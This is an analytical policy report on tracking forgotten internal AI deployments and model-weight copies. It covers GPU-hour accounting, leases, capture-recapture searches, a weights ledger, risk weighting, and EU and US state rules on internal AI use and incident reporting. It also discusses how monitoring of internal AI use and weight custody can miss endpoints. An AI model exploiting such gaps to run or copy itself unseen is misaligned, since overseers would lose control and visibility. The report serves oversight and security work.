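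An error of 1 per cent could still be small enough to rule out a large secret training run. If each GPU can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and a job achieves 40 per cent of that, 144,000 GPU-hours amount to about 2 × 10²³ operations. Ansari notes that the EU's AI Act presumes a model has high-impact capabilities above 10²⁵ operations, roughly 50 times as many. Over a year, the same error would add up to about a quarter of that threshold. But running a model takes far less hardware than training one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts efficient inference at dozens to low hundreds of closely connected chips. A balance accurate enough to satisfy a treaty inspector could therefore still miss many forgotten endpoints.

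Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty with plutonium. The newspaper Dawn reported that a reprocessing plant at Tokaimura in Japan had extracted 6,890 kilograms since 1977, which was 206 kilograms, or about 3 per cent, less than the original estimate. An official attributed most of the gap to poor measurement and miscalculation, but the missing amount would have been enough for 25 bombs. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* revisits an argument by Miller that accounting cannot meet its detection goals at plants that handle large quantities of plutonium. The same percentage error leaves more plutonium unaccounted for at a larger plant, just as it would leave more GPUs unaccounted for in a larger cluster.

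### Matching each GPU to a job and an owner

The US Department of Energy's glossary entry *Material unaccounted for* explains that a gap between the recorded inventory and the physical inventory is normal at a nuclear plant that measures material in bulk. At a site that handles separate items, the gap should be zero, and any other result needs investigating. GPU-hours behave like bulk material, but GPUs are separate items with serial numbers.

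A developer can therefore check each GPU by finding which programs are using it or its memory, looking up the job the scheduler assigned there, and comparing the job's owner with the current staff list. If Ruth had run her endpoint on the company's cluster without going through the scheduler, the check would have produced the serial numbers of eight GPUs that were running a program but had no job assigned.

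Li (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, tried to link records of jobs on Alibaba's 155,410 GPUs to a summary of when each job was submitted, started and ended. Over six months, only 47.1 per cent of the runs matched, covering 58.8 per cent of the GPU-hours. Most of the rest was unmatched because of a gap in the data. Coverage rose abruptly around day 108, and from day 110 onwards Li matched all but about 109 GPU-hours out of 251.9 million. A developer trying this for the first time should probably expect bad records to leave a large remainder, and will have to fix them before it can see any other cause.

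Even a perfect match does not show that anyone still wants the work. Suppose a project ended in June but its account is still open, and a script keeps using eight GPUs under it for 30 days. The 5,760 GPU-hours count as attributed work because the account belongs to a real project with a real manager, so the unattributed remainder is zero. Reorganisations make this harder to spot, because when administrators move an account in Slurm, its past usage stays under the old part of the organisation and a report on the new part can leave it out.

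Ruth's rented server would leave no remainder either, because neither the cluster's capacity nor the attributed work includes it. It would appear only on the cloud bill.

An expected end date would expose both cases. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a system for scientific AI agents. The system keeps a registry of every long job's purpose, resources and expected duration, and compares the time each job has taken with the time its owner expected. Ruth's two-week test had been running for 213 days by 1 October, about 15 times as long as planned, and that ratio would be the same whichever project paid. If nobody declared a duration, the system treats the result as unknown instead of assuming the job is fine. A developer should do the same, or staff could avoid questions by leaving the field blank.

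### How many orphans exist at once

The number of orphaned resources at any moment depends on how quickly they arise and how long they last:

standing number = new orphans per year × average lifetime in years.

Suppose 300 people leave a developer each year. Each has four resources that would remain after they leave, such as a server, a scheduled job or a storage folder, and the handover misses 5 per cent of these. That produces 300 × 4 × 0.05 = 60 orphaned resources a year. If each lasts six months on average, there are about 30 at any time.

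Under a 90-day lease, a resource stops unless a current owner renews it, so it can run for at most 90 days after its owner leaves. The number of orphaned resources running at any one time is then at most 60 × 90 ÷ 365, or about 15. It would probably be closer to 7, because the average lease would be halfway through when the owner left.

All these inputs are illustrative. The table changes one at a time.

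| Change to the example | New orphans a year | Standing number without leases | Upper limit with 90-day leases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 30 | 15 |
| Handover misses 1% | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Handover misses 17% | 204 | 102 | 50 |
| Each leaver has 20 lasting resources | 300 | 150 | 74 |
| Orphans last two years on average | 60 | 120 | 15 |
| 300 people a year also change teams, with equally poor handovers | 120 | 60 | 30 |

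The 17 per cent comes from the audit of transfers at US Customs and Border Protection. It is a count of permissions, so it suggests only that 5 per cent could be far too low. The row with 20 resources may be more realistic for a developer whose staff use AI agents to set up resources.

Leases help most when orphans would otherwise last a long time, and an average lifetime may not show how many do. If half of the 60 orphans last one month and half last eleven, the average is still six months, but about 27 or 28 of the 30 present on any given day would be the long-lived ones.

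The standing number of orphans also fluctuates. If orphans arise independently, a developer with an average of 30 could easily have 20 one month and 40 another, so a fall from 30 to 22 after a new policy would be weak evidence that the policy worked.

### How leases fail

Under a strict lease, Ruth's endpoint would have stopped on 16 March, when her two weeks were up. If she had renewed it for 90 days to run the one more comparison she wanted, it would have stopped on 14 June, the day before she changed teams.

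This protection disappears when renewal becomes automatic. If Ruth had clicked "renew" out of habit on 14 June and again on 12 September, the endpoint would have run until 11 December, more than two months after she left. A script could renew the lease indefinitely, and so could a well-meant rule that extends the lease of anything in use, because a forgotten evaluation that runs every night would count as use.

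Automatic renewal can leave a company with more orphans than if it had no leases. Suppose a fifth of the 60 orphans created each year renew their own leases, and nobody investigates them because their leases are current. If none of them stop, after five years the company would have 60 self-renewing orphans and up to 12 ordinary ones, compared with 30 orphans in the example without leases.

A developer can make this less likely by accepting renewals only from a current member of the team responsible, and never from the resource's own service account. It can also ask for a one-line reason and send the third renewal to a manager. People who must renew 50 leases at once will still approve them all without reading them, so the developer should probably reserve short leases for important resources, such as endpoints that serve unreleased models.

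O'Gara and colleagues discuss a hardware counterpart, in which a chip would stop working when its licence ran out after a set amount of computation, rather than on a set date. That suits a regulator worried about large training runs, but it is a poor way to catch forgotten endpoints, because an unused endpoint does so little computation that its licence could last for years.

### Estimating the unseen from two searches

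These calculations all depend on guesses about handovers and lifetimes. A developer can get a more direct estimate by searching twice, using a method ecologists call capture-recapture.

Suppose one team goes through the cloud bills and finds 60 forgotten resources. Another scans the network and finds 50, and 30 resources appear on both lists. The second team therefore found half of the first team's 60. If it finds half of everything, its 50 must be half of the total, so the total is 100. In general,

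estimated total = (found by first search × found by second search) ÷ found by both.

The two teams found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different resources between them, so an estimated 20 remain unfound. The company has to record which resources both teams found because, as *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains, the method does not work without that overlap.

Software engineers have long used the same idea to estimate how many faults remain after several people have inspected a document. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) traces this use to Eick and others, and gives Chapman's version of the formula, which adds one to each count. That version gives about 99 here. The usual 95 per cent range is about 84 to 115, so between 4 and 35 could still be unfound. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014)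 says suitable estimates in software inspection need at least four inspectors, which suggests that two searches are too few.

That range also leaves out the most serious error, which comes from resources that neither search can detect. Suppose 40 more resources sit in accounts that engineers opened privately with other providers, and so appear on no company bill or network. The searches still find 60 and 50 with 30 in common, and the estimate is still 100. The true total is 140, so 60 remain unfound rather than the estimated 20.

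Milder overlaps between searches also distort the estimate. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) gives an example with three searches. The second search has a 60 per cent chance of finding each item the first has found and a 50 per cent chance of finding each of the rest. Treating the two as independent gives an estimate that the searches have found 95.4 per cent of the population. The true figure is 87.5 per cent, so nearly three times as much is missing as the estimate implies.

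Some mistakes make the estimate too high. *Estimating the number of entities with vacancies using administrative and online data* (2021) describes negative dependence, in which an item in one source is less likely to appear in the other. This would happen if the second team skipped the areas that the first had covered. Poor matching has a similar effect. If five of the 30 shared resources appear under a project name on one list and a network address on the other, and nobody notices that they are the same, the estimated total rises from 100 to 120.

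Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a related method on a system where the true number of actions was known. Programs replayed recorded sessions of AI agents while Theodoro repeatedly killed and restarted the components that carried the logs, so some actions were missing from the logs. The estimate combined the incomplete logs with a record of what the actions had changed by the end. Its 95 per cent range contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of problems with their records, and counting those as failures would put the result just below the standard set in advance.

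When Theodoro used only the two kinds of log, the range contained the true number in just 10 of the 277 runs. The record of the end state was essential because it did not depend on the same equipment as the logs. Likewise, a developer would do better to use the cloud bill and a network scan than two searches that both start from the official inventory.

Theodoro also found that the estimate can fail without warning. In a simulation, the logs lost an additional fifth of the actions that the end-state record could not show. The estimated range barely widened, but it then contained the true number only 19 per cent of the time. Theodoro concludes that people have to check the design of the logs to know whether such an estimate is reliable, because the estimate itself does not show the problem.

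Planting known leftovers offers a partial check on a search. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* describes experiments by Briand and others that put known faults back into documents to give the researchers a true count for comparison. A developer could set up 20 harmless endpoints, record their leases as expired while leaving them running, and see how many a search finds. If it finds 12, its success rate is about 60 per cent, though with so few endpoints the real rate could be from about 40 to 80 per cent. The planners should put some endpoints in awkward places, such as a personal cloud account, because otherwise the test will omit the same places they overlook.

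### A ledger for model copies

A stored copy of a model uses almost no compute, so accounting for GPU-hours won't reveal it. Copying one terabyte of weights over a 10-gigabit-per-second office connection takes about 13 minutes and needs no GPU. A developer therefore needs a separate record of copies, with at least four entries for each copy.

| Entry | For Ruth's copy | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
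| Location | A storage folder in her cloud project | Finding the copy and checking who can read it |
| Parent model | The original helpful-only checkpoint | Knowing which later fixes and restrictions the copy lacks |
| Owner | Ruth until 15 June, then a named colleague | Having someone to ask |
| Expiry | 16 March | Deleting the copy unless its owner gives a reason to keep it |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* contains the nearest published proposal to a ledger of model copies. It proposes a registry where operators would record the checkpoints from each training run and everything needed to repeat it, and suggests keeping the registry encrypted because it would be so sensitive. A ledger of copies needs similar care, because a thief could use it to locate them.

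The nuclear stocktake works well for copies because they are separate items. Suppose the ledger starts the month with 400 copies, and staff record 60 new ones and 40 deletions, leaving 420. If a scan of the company's storage finds 423, three copies are missing from the ledger, and the company can investigate those three individually. A scan can recognise exact copies by their digital fingerprints, short codes calculated from a file's contents. But fine-tuning a model or saving it in a different format changes the fingerprint, so the company depends on somebody recording the parent model when an altered copy is made.

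The parent entry also lets the company update or delete outdated copies whenever a safety team fixes the original.

### Judging the risk that remains

Finding the last unexplained GPU-hours may do little for safety. For each leftover, the expected harm in a year is roughly

chance that someone misuses it × harm if they do.

The chance that a leftover deployment causes harm depends mainly on who can reach it, and the severity of that harm depends mainly on what the model can do. The number of GPU-hours it uses affects both only slightly. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that some of the most worrying uses of AI chips, such as weapons development, may not need exceptionally large amounts of compute.

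In the table, the chances and the units of harm are invented.

| Leftover | GPU-hours a month | Chance of misuse in a year | Harm if misused | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run for a small public model, on 200 isolated GPUs | 144,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.001 |
| Ruth's endpoint, open to the company network | 5,760 | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| Stored copy of the strongest model, readable by all staff | Almost none | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |

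The training run is by far the most wasteful. It would cost $288,000 a month at $2 a GPU-hour, which is a good reason to stop it. But the stored copy would be more dangerous than the training run even if its chance of misuse were a hundredth of the figure in the table.

A developer can combine this with the estimate from two searches. Suppose four of the 80 resources that the teams found, or 5 per cent, contained the weights of a powerful model. If each of the 20 still unfound has the same 5 per cent chance of containing such weights, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. With 35 unfound, it is about 83 per cent. Both figures could be too low. A copy of a model on a disk is harder to find than a running server, so copies may well be more common among the resources that both searches missed.

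The company can also reduce the risk from leftovers it never finds. Cancelling old keys can cut off an endpoint that still depends on them, and blocking outgoing traffic by default makes it harder to send a copy of a model elsewhere. Restricting who can read the strongest models limits how many unlisted copies staff can make in future. With one week, a developer would probably do more good by listing every person and service account with access to those models than by tracing the missing 144,000 GPU-hours.

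## What laws and company documents require

Laws and company policies can require a developer to track its model copies and who can access them. These documents show what a developer must do or intends to do, but not whether it does so. The US immigration service, for example, often broke its own rule on changing service-account passwords.

### The EU's registry of model weights

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the closest thing in regulation to a record of model copies. Developers of the most capable models can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they may use other methods instead, and the Commission could begin enforcing the Act's rules for these models from 2 August 2026.

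The Code's security appendix covers weights that the public cannot download. Signatories should be able to account for every stored copy of these weights, also called parameters, through "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where model parameters are stored". They should also encrypt stored weights and set up alerts for copying to unmanaged devices. They should give access only to people and software that need it, and recheck that access at least every six months.

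Ruth's checkpoint would belong in that registry from the day she copied it. The copying alert might not have gone off, because her cloud project was in her employer's account and could count as managed. The access check looks more useful. If someone had authorised her endpoint on 2 March, a check would have been due by 2 September. Ruth had changed teams by then but still worked at the company, so she could have explained that the test was over.

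The Code also covers versions of a leading model with few or no safeguards, which would include Ruth's helpful-only copy. The security commitment lasts until the weights are public or the company has securely deleted them, even if the project ends sooner. Models less capable than one the public can already download are exempt. A forgotten old checkpoint could therefore drop out of scope, which is reasonable because a thief would gain little from it.

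The registry must record where weights are, but the appendix does not mention an owner or an expiry date. There is no similar requirement for running jobs or GPU time. Signatories can replace the registry with another measure that achieves the same accountability, and can phase in their security measures as models become more capable.

If the company found Ruth's endpoint and saw no sign of misuse, it would not have to report a serious incident. The missing registry entry would probably belong in the company's own review, due at least every 12 months, of how well it has followed its safety framework. If an outsider had stolen the weights, the company would normally have to send the EU's AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved.

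The Code's introduction also says that information about the causes of an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a developer learns of it, so signatories are expected to keep relevant records from the start. Otherwise, a developer could lose evidence such as the log entry with Ruth listed as the endpoint's creator.

### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It is a milder successor to a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned fork of a covered model is covered too.

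Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from staff as well as outsiders, and how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

None of this requires a developer to list its internal deployments. The developer must describe its approach, which need not include an inventory. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so starting Ruth's endpoint would not trigger a public transparency report. The framework must also explain how the developer reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively internally", but a two-week test is unlikely to count as extensive use.

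SB 53 requires a developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every quarter, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. If an assessment missed Ruth's endpoint, the summary would omit it too. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about these risks, except those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. That exception would probably protect a company that had searched carefully and missed one endpoint, but a company that claimed to monitor everything without ever having searched would have a weaker defence.

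Under SB 53, unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft, is a reportable critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a thief copied the weights from Ruth's folder and nobody was hurt, the developer could discover the theft and have no duty under that law to report it as an incident.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) replaced the act's original provisions with a text much closer to California's law, and BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) lists the governor's signature on 27 March 2026. The act defines an incident the same way as California's law, but developers must report one within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days.

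An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the New York law. Large developers must file a statement with the office that covers their ownership, addresses and contacts, but not the models they are running. The office can make rules and consider additional reporting requirements, so it may be able to ask for figures on internal deployments without new legislation.

The Illinois governor signed a third law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo an annual independent audit begin a year later, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the act, the auditor must check whether a large developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks, public reports and internal-use summaries,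 assess the company's internal controls in detail, and describe any material deviations.

An auditor could find Ruth's endpoint quickly by starting from the cloud bill and looking for each machine in the company's registry. Checking the accuracy of 50 entries picked from the registry would never reveal the endpoint, because it isn't listed there. The comparison with the bill matters only if the company's framework commits it to keeping a complete registry, because the law doesn't require one.

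| Question about Ruth's endpoint | EU Code | California | New York, from 2027 | Illinois, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company look for it? | Indirectly, through access checks every six months | No explicit duty | No explicit duty | No explicit duty; annual audits from 2028 |
| Must it be on a list? | The stored weights must be | No | No | No |
| Must the company report it as an incident if nobody misused it? | No | No | No | No |
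| What if someone stole the weights but nobody was hurt? | Report within 5 days | No incident report | No incident report | No incident report |
| What if the theft led to an injury? | Report within 5 days | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |

All three states allow only 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

In New York and Illinois, a large developer that breaks its own framework can be penalized up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. These penalties make company promises more credible, but they also give lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. A company that promises to register every copy of the weights would break that promise by forgetting one checkpoint, while a promise to "apply strong access controls" is much harder to break. The penalty depends on the severity of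 the violation, so a stray test copy would probably not lead to a large fine, but a cautious company may still prefer the vaguer wording.

### Fewer copies, in fewer places

The research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights* in 2024, before any of these laws existed. The report advised developers to move all copies of their weights onto a small number of monitored systems with controlled access, and to reduce the number of people who can reach the weights.

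Signatories of the European Commission's Code must explain to the AI Office how their security measures meet their goals, including how far they follow relevant guidance, such as the RAND report. A separate RAND list links safeguards for stored weights, such as encryption and restricted physical access, to the attacks they address. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template from the evaluation organisation METR, also includes encryption among the protections for unreleased weights.

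The central storage RAND recommends is easier to police than the EU's registry, but less convenient for researchers. If a company allows weights in only three storage systems, any copy a scan finds elsewhere is a problem, whoever owns it. With a registry, weights can be anywhere as long as someone registers them, so staff have to compare every scan result with the registry. Under central storage, Ruth would have had to run her test inside an approved system or ask for an exception. If exceptions took weeks, some researchers would probably make private copies, as staff elsewhere do when the official route is slow.

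### What four developers have disclosed

Company statements cover some of the same topics, but they usually omit the figures needed to judge how complete the controls are. The table draws on Anthropic's security and incident reports from 2026, OpenAI's 2024 post on its research infrastructure, Google's account of testing its tool for abandoned projects, and Microsoft's security progress reports.

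| Subject | Stated | Partly stated | Absent from these documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of internal deployments | Microsoft centrally tracks over 98% of its production infrastructure | Anthropic is moving its internal agents to centrally managed infrastructure; Google tried its tool on its own projects | How many models each company runs internally, and how many were missing from its lists |
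| Copies of weights | OpenAI requires several people to approve access to storage containing weights, and the permission expires | Anthropic cut the number of accounts with standing access | How many copies exist, and what share are in a registry |
| Internal monitoring | Anthropic had reviewed only a sample of transcripts for most evaluations | Anthropic has added live monitors to its cyber evaluations | What share of all internal use is monitored |
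| Unexplained compute | Nothing | Nothing | How much GPU time has no known job or current owner |

These documents had different purposes, and a company may well have a figure it left out. OpenAI's post is also more than two years old. The table therefore shows what outsiders can learn from these disclosures and does not rank the companies' security.

Published safety levels describe the protection a company intends for a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), for example, notes that Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 under a standard called ASL-3, but a reader can't tell from that label whether an old copy in someone's test project has the same protection.

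Anthropic made two relevant changes to the policies around its safety framework in April 2026. Early in the month, it announced that it had completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Longer retention could help investigators trace an old deployment, though Anthropic did not say in the announcement that it now keeps logs for longer. Later that month, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, the power to request an outside review of its risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewer. The change does not make such a review automatic.

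### The case against blaming staff

The person who set up a forgotten system often knows the most about it, which is one more reason to follow the NCSC's advice against blaming staff for shadow IT. Punishing Ruth would not give the next researcher an easier way to run a short test, and it might stop her old colleagues from mentioning two more endpoints like hers.

The European Commission's Code is less consistent on this point. Its definition of "insider threats" covers both accidental leaks and industrial espionage, and its suggested measures include background checks and periodic tests of staff integrity. These measures make sense against spies, but an engineer who finds an old checkpoint in their own folder may be less willing to report it to a team whose job is to catch spies. But elsewhere the Code lists signs of a healthy risk culture, such as staff who feel comfortable raising concerns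 and managers who act on them. Its introduction also says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, a principle that a company could extend to its own employees.

The Illinois law's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they disclose a serious danger or a violation of the law. Ruth's job might qualify, but the law would protect her only from retaliation for the disclosure and would probably still allow discipline for leaving the server running. A developer that wants staff to admit such mistakes must itself promise not to discipline them for what they admit. The promise can reasonably exclude people who deliberately hid a copy or ignored repeated requests to delete one.

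### The dispute over disclosure

*AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, an essay by a former OpenAI employee, argues that outsiders should assume a company can't see all its internal AI use unless it specifically says it can. It recommends that companies, at a minimum, log all internal use of their most advanced models, analyse the logs and follow up on anything worrying. It also recommends controls that can take effect immediately in the most urgent cases.

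The essay is right that outsiders need an explicit statement, but a general one would not be enough. Suppose a company announces that it logs every prompt sent to its 200 internal endpoints. That could be true even if it had another 20 endpoints it didn't know about. To judge the claim, a reader would need to know how the company compiled its list, when it last searched for missing endpoints and how many it found. Silence is weak evidence of poor monitoring, because a company may have good controls and see no benefit in describing them.

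Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some of this private. A list of where weights are stored would help a thief, and details of unreleased models or the amount of computing used for them would help competitors. All three state laws let developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from published documents, but developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Illinois lawmakers clarified how audits should protect proprietary information after Anthropic and others raised concerns, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

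Security is a much stronger reason to withhold locations than percentages. A thief would learn little from knowing that a company can match 97 per cent of its GPU-hours to a current owner. Reputation is probably a bigger obstacle to disclosure, because the first company to admit that it found 40 unlisted endpoints would look worse than a rival that never searched. If a regulator required the same figures from every large developer, honest companies would be at less of a disadvantage, though companies that searched carelessly would still report the best figures.

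As a compromise, companies could give the figures to regulators in confidence. The quarterly summaries of internal risk would be a suitable place to report the number of unlisted deployments and explain how the company searched for them, because all three states already exempt these summaries from public-records requests. The public would still learn very little. The states will publish anonymised information about critical safety incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois, but a forgotten endpoint that nobody misused would not count as such an incident.

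Outsiders would learn more from a confidential audit with a public verdict. A commenter on *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* suggested that an outside auditor could read internal policies a company doesn't want to publish and announce whether they were good or gave cause for concern. The Illinois General Assembly's law applies a similar idea to a company's compliance. A developer can make the auditor work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying, but it must let the auditor see unredacted documents. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 10373*, introduced in May 2026, also proposes third-party compliance checks.

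The value of the verdict depends on what the auditor was allowed to examine, since a company could pass an audit of its production systems while its test accounts went unchecked. The Illinois report must describe the audit's methods and the information the auditor reviewed, but the company can redact parts of the published version. A developer could help readers judge the audit, at little risk to its security, by leaving three figures unredacted: the share of its cloud spending that the audit covered, the number of unlisted deployments the auditor found, and the number of planted test endpoints the search caught.
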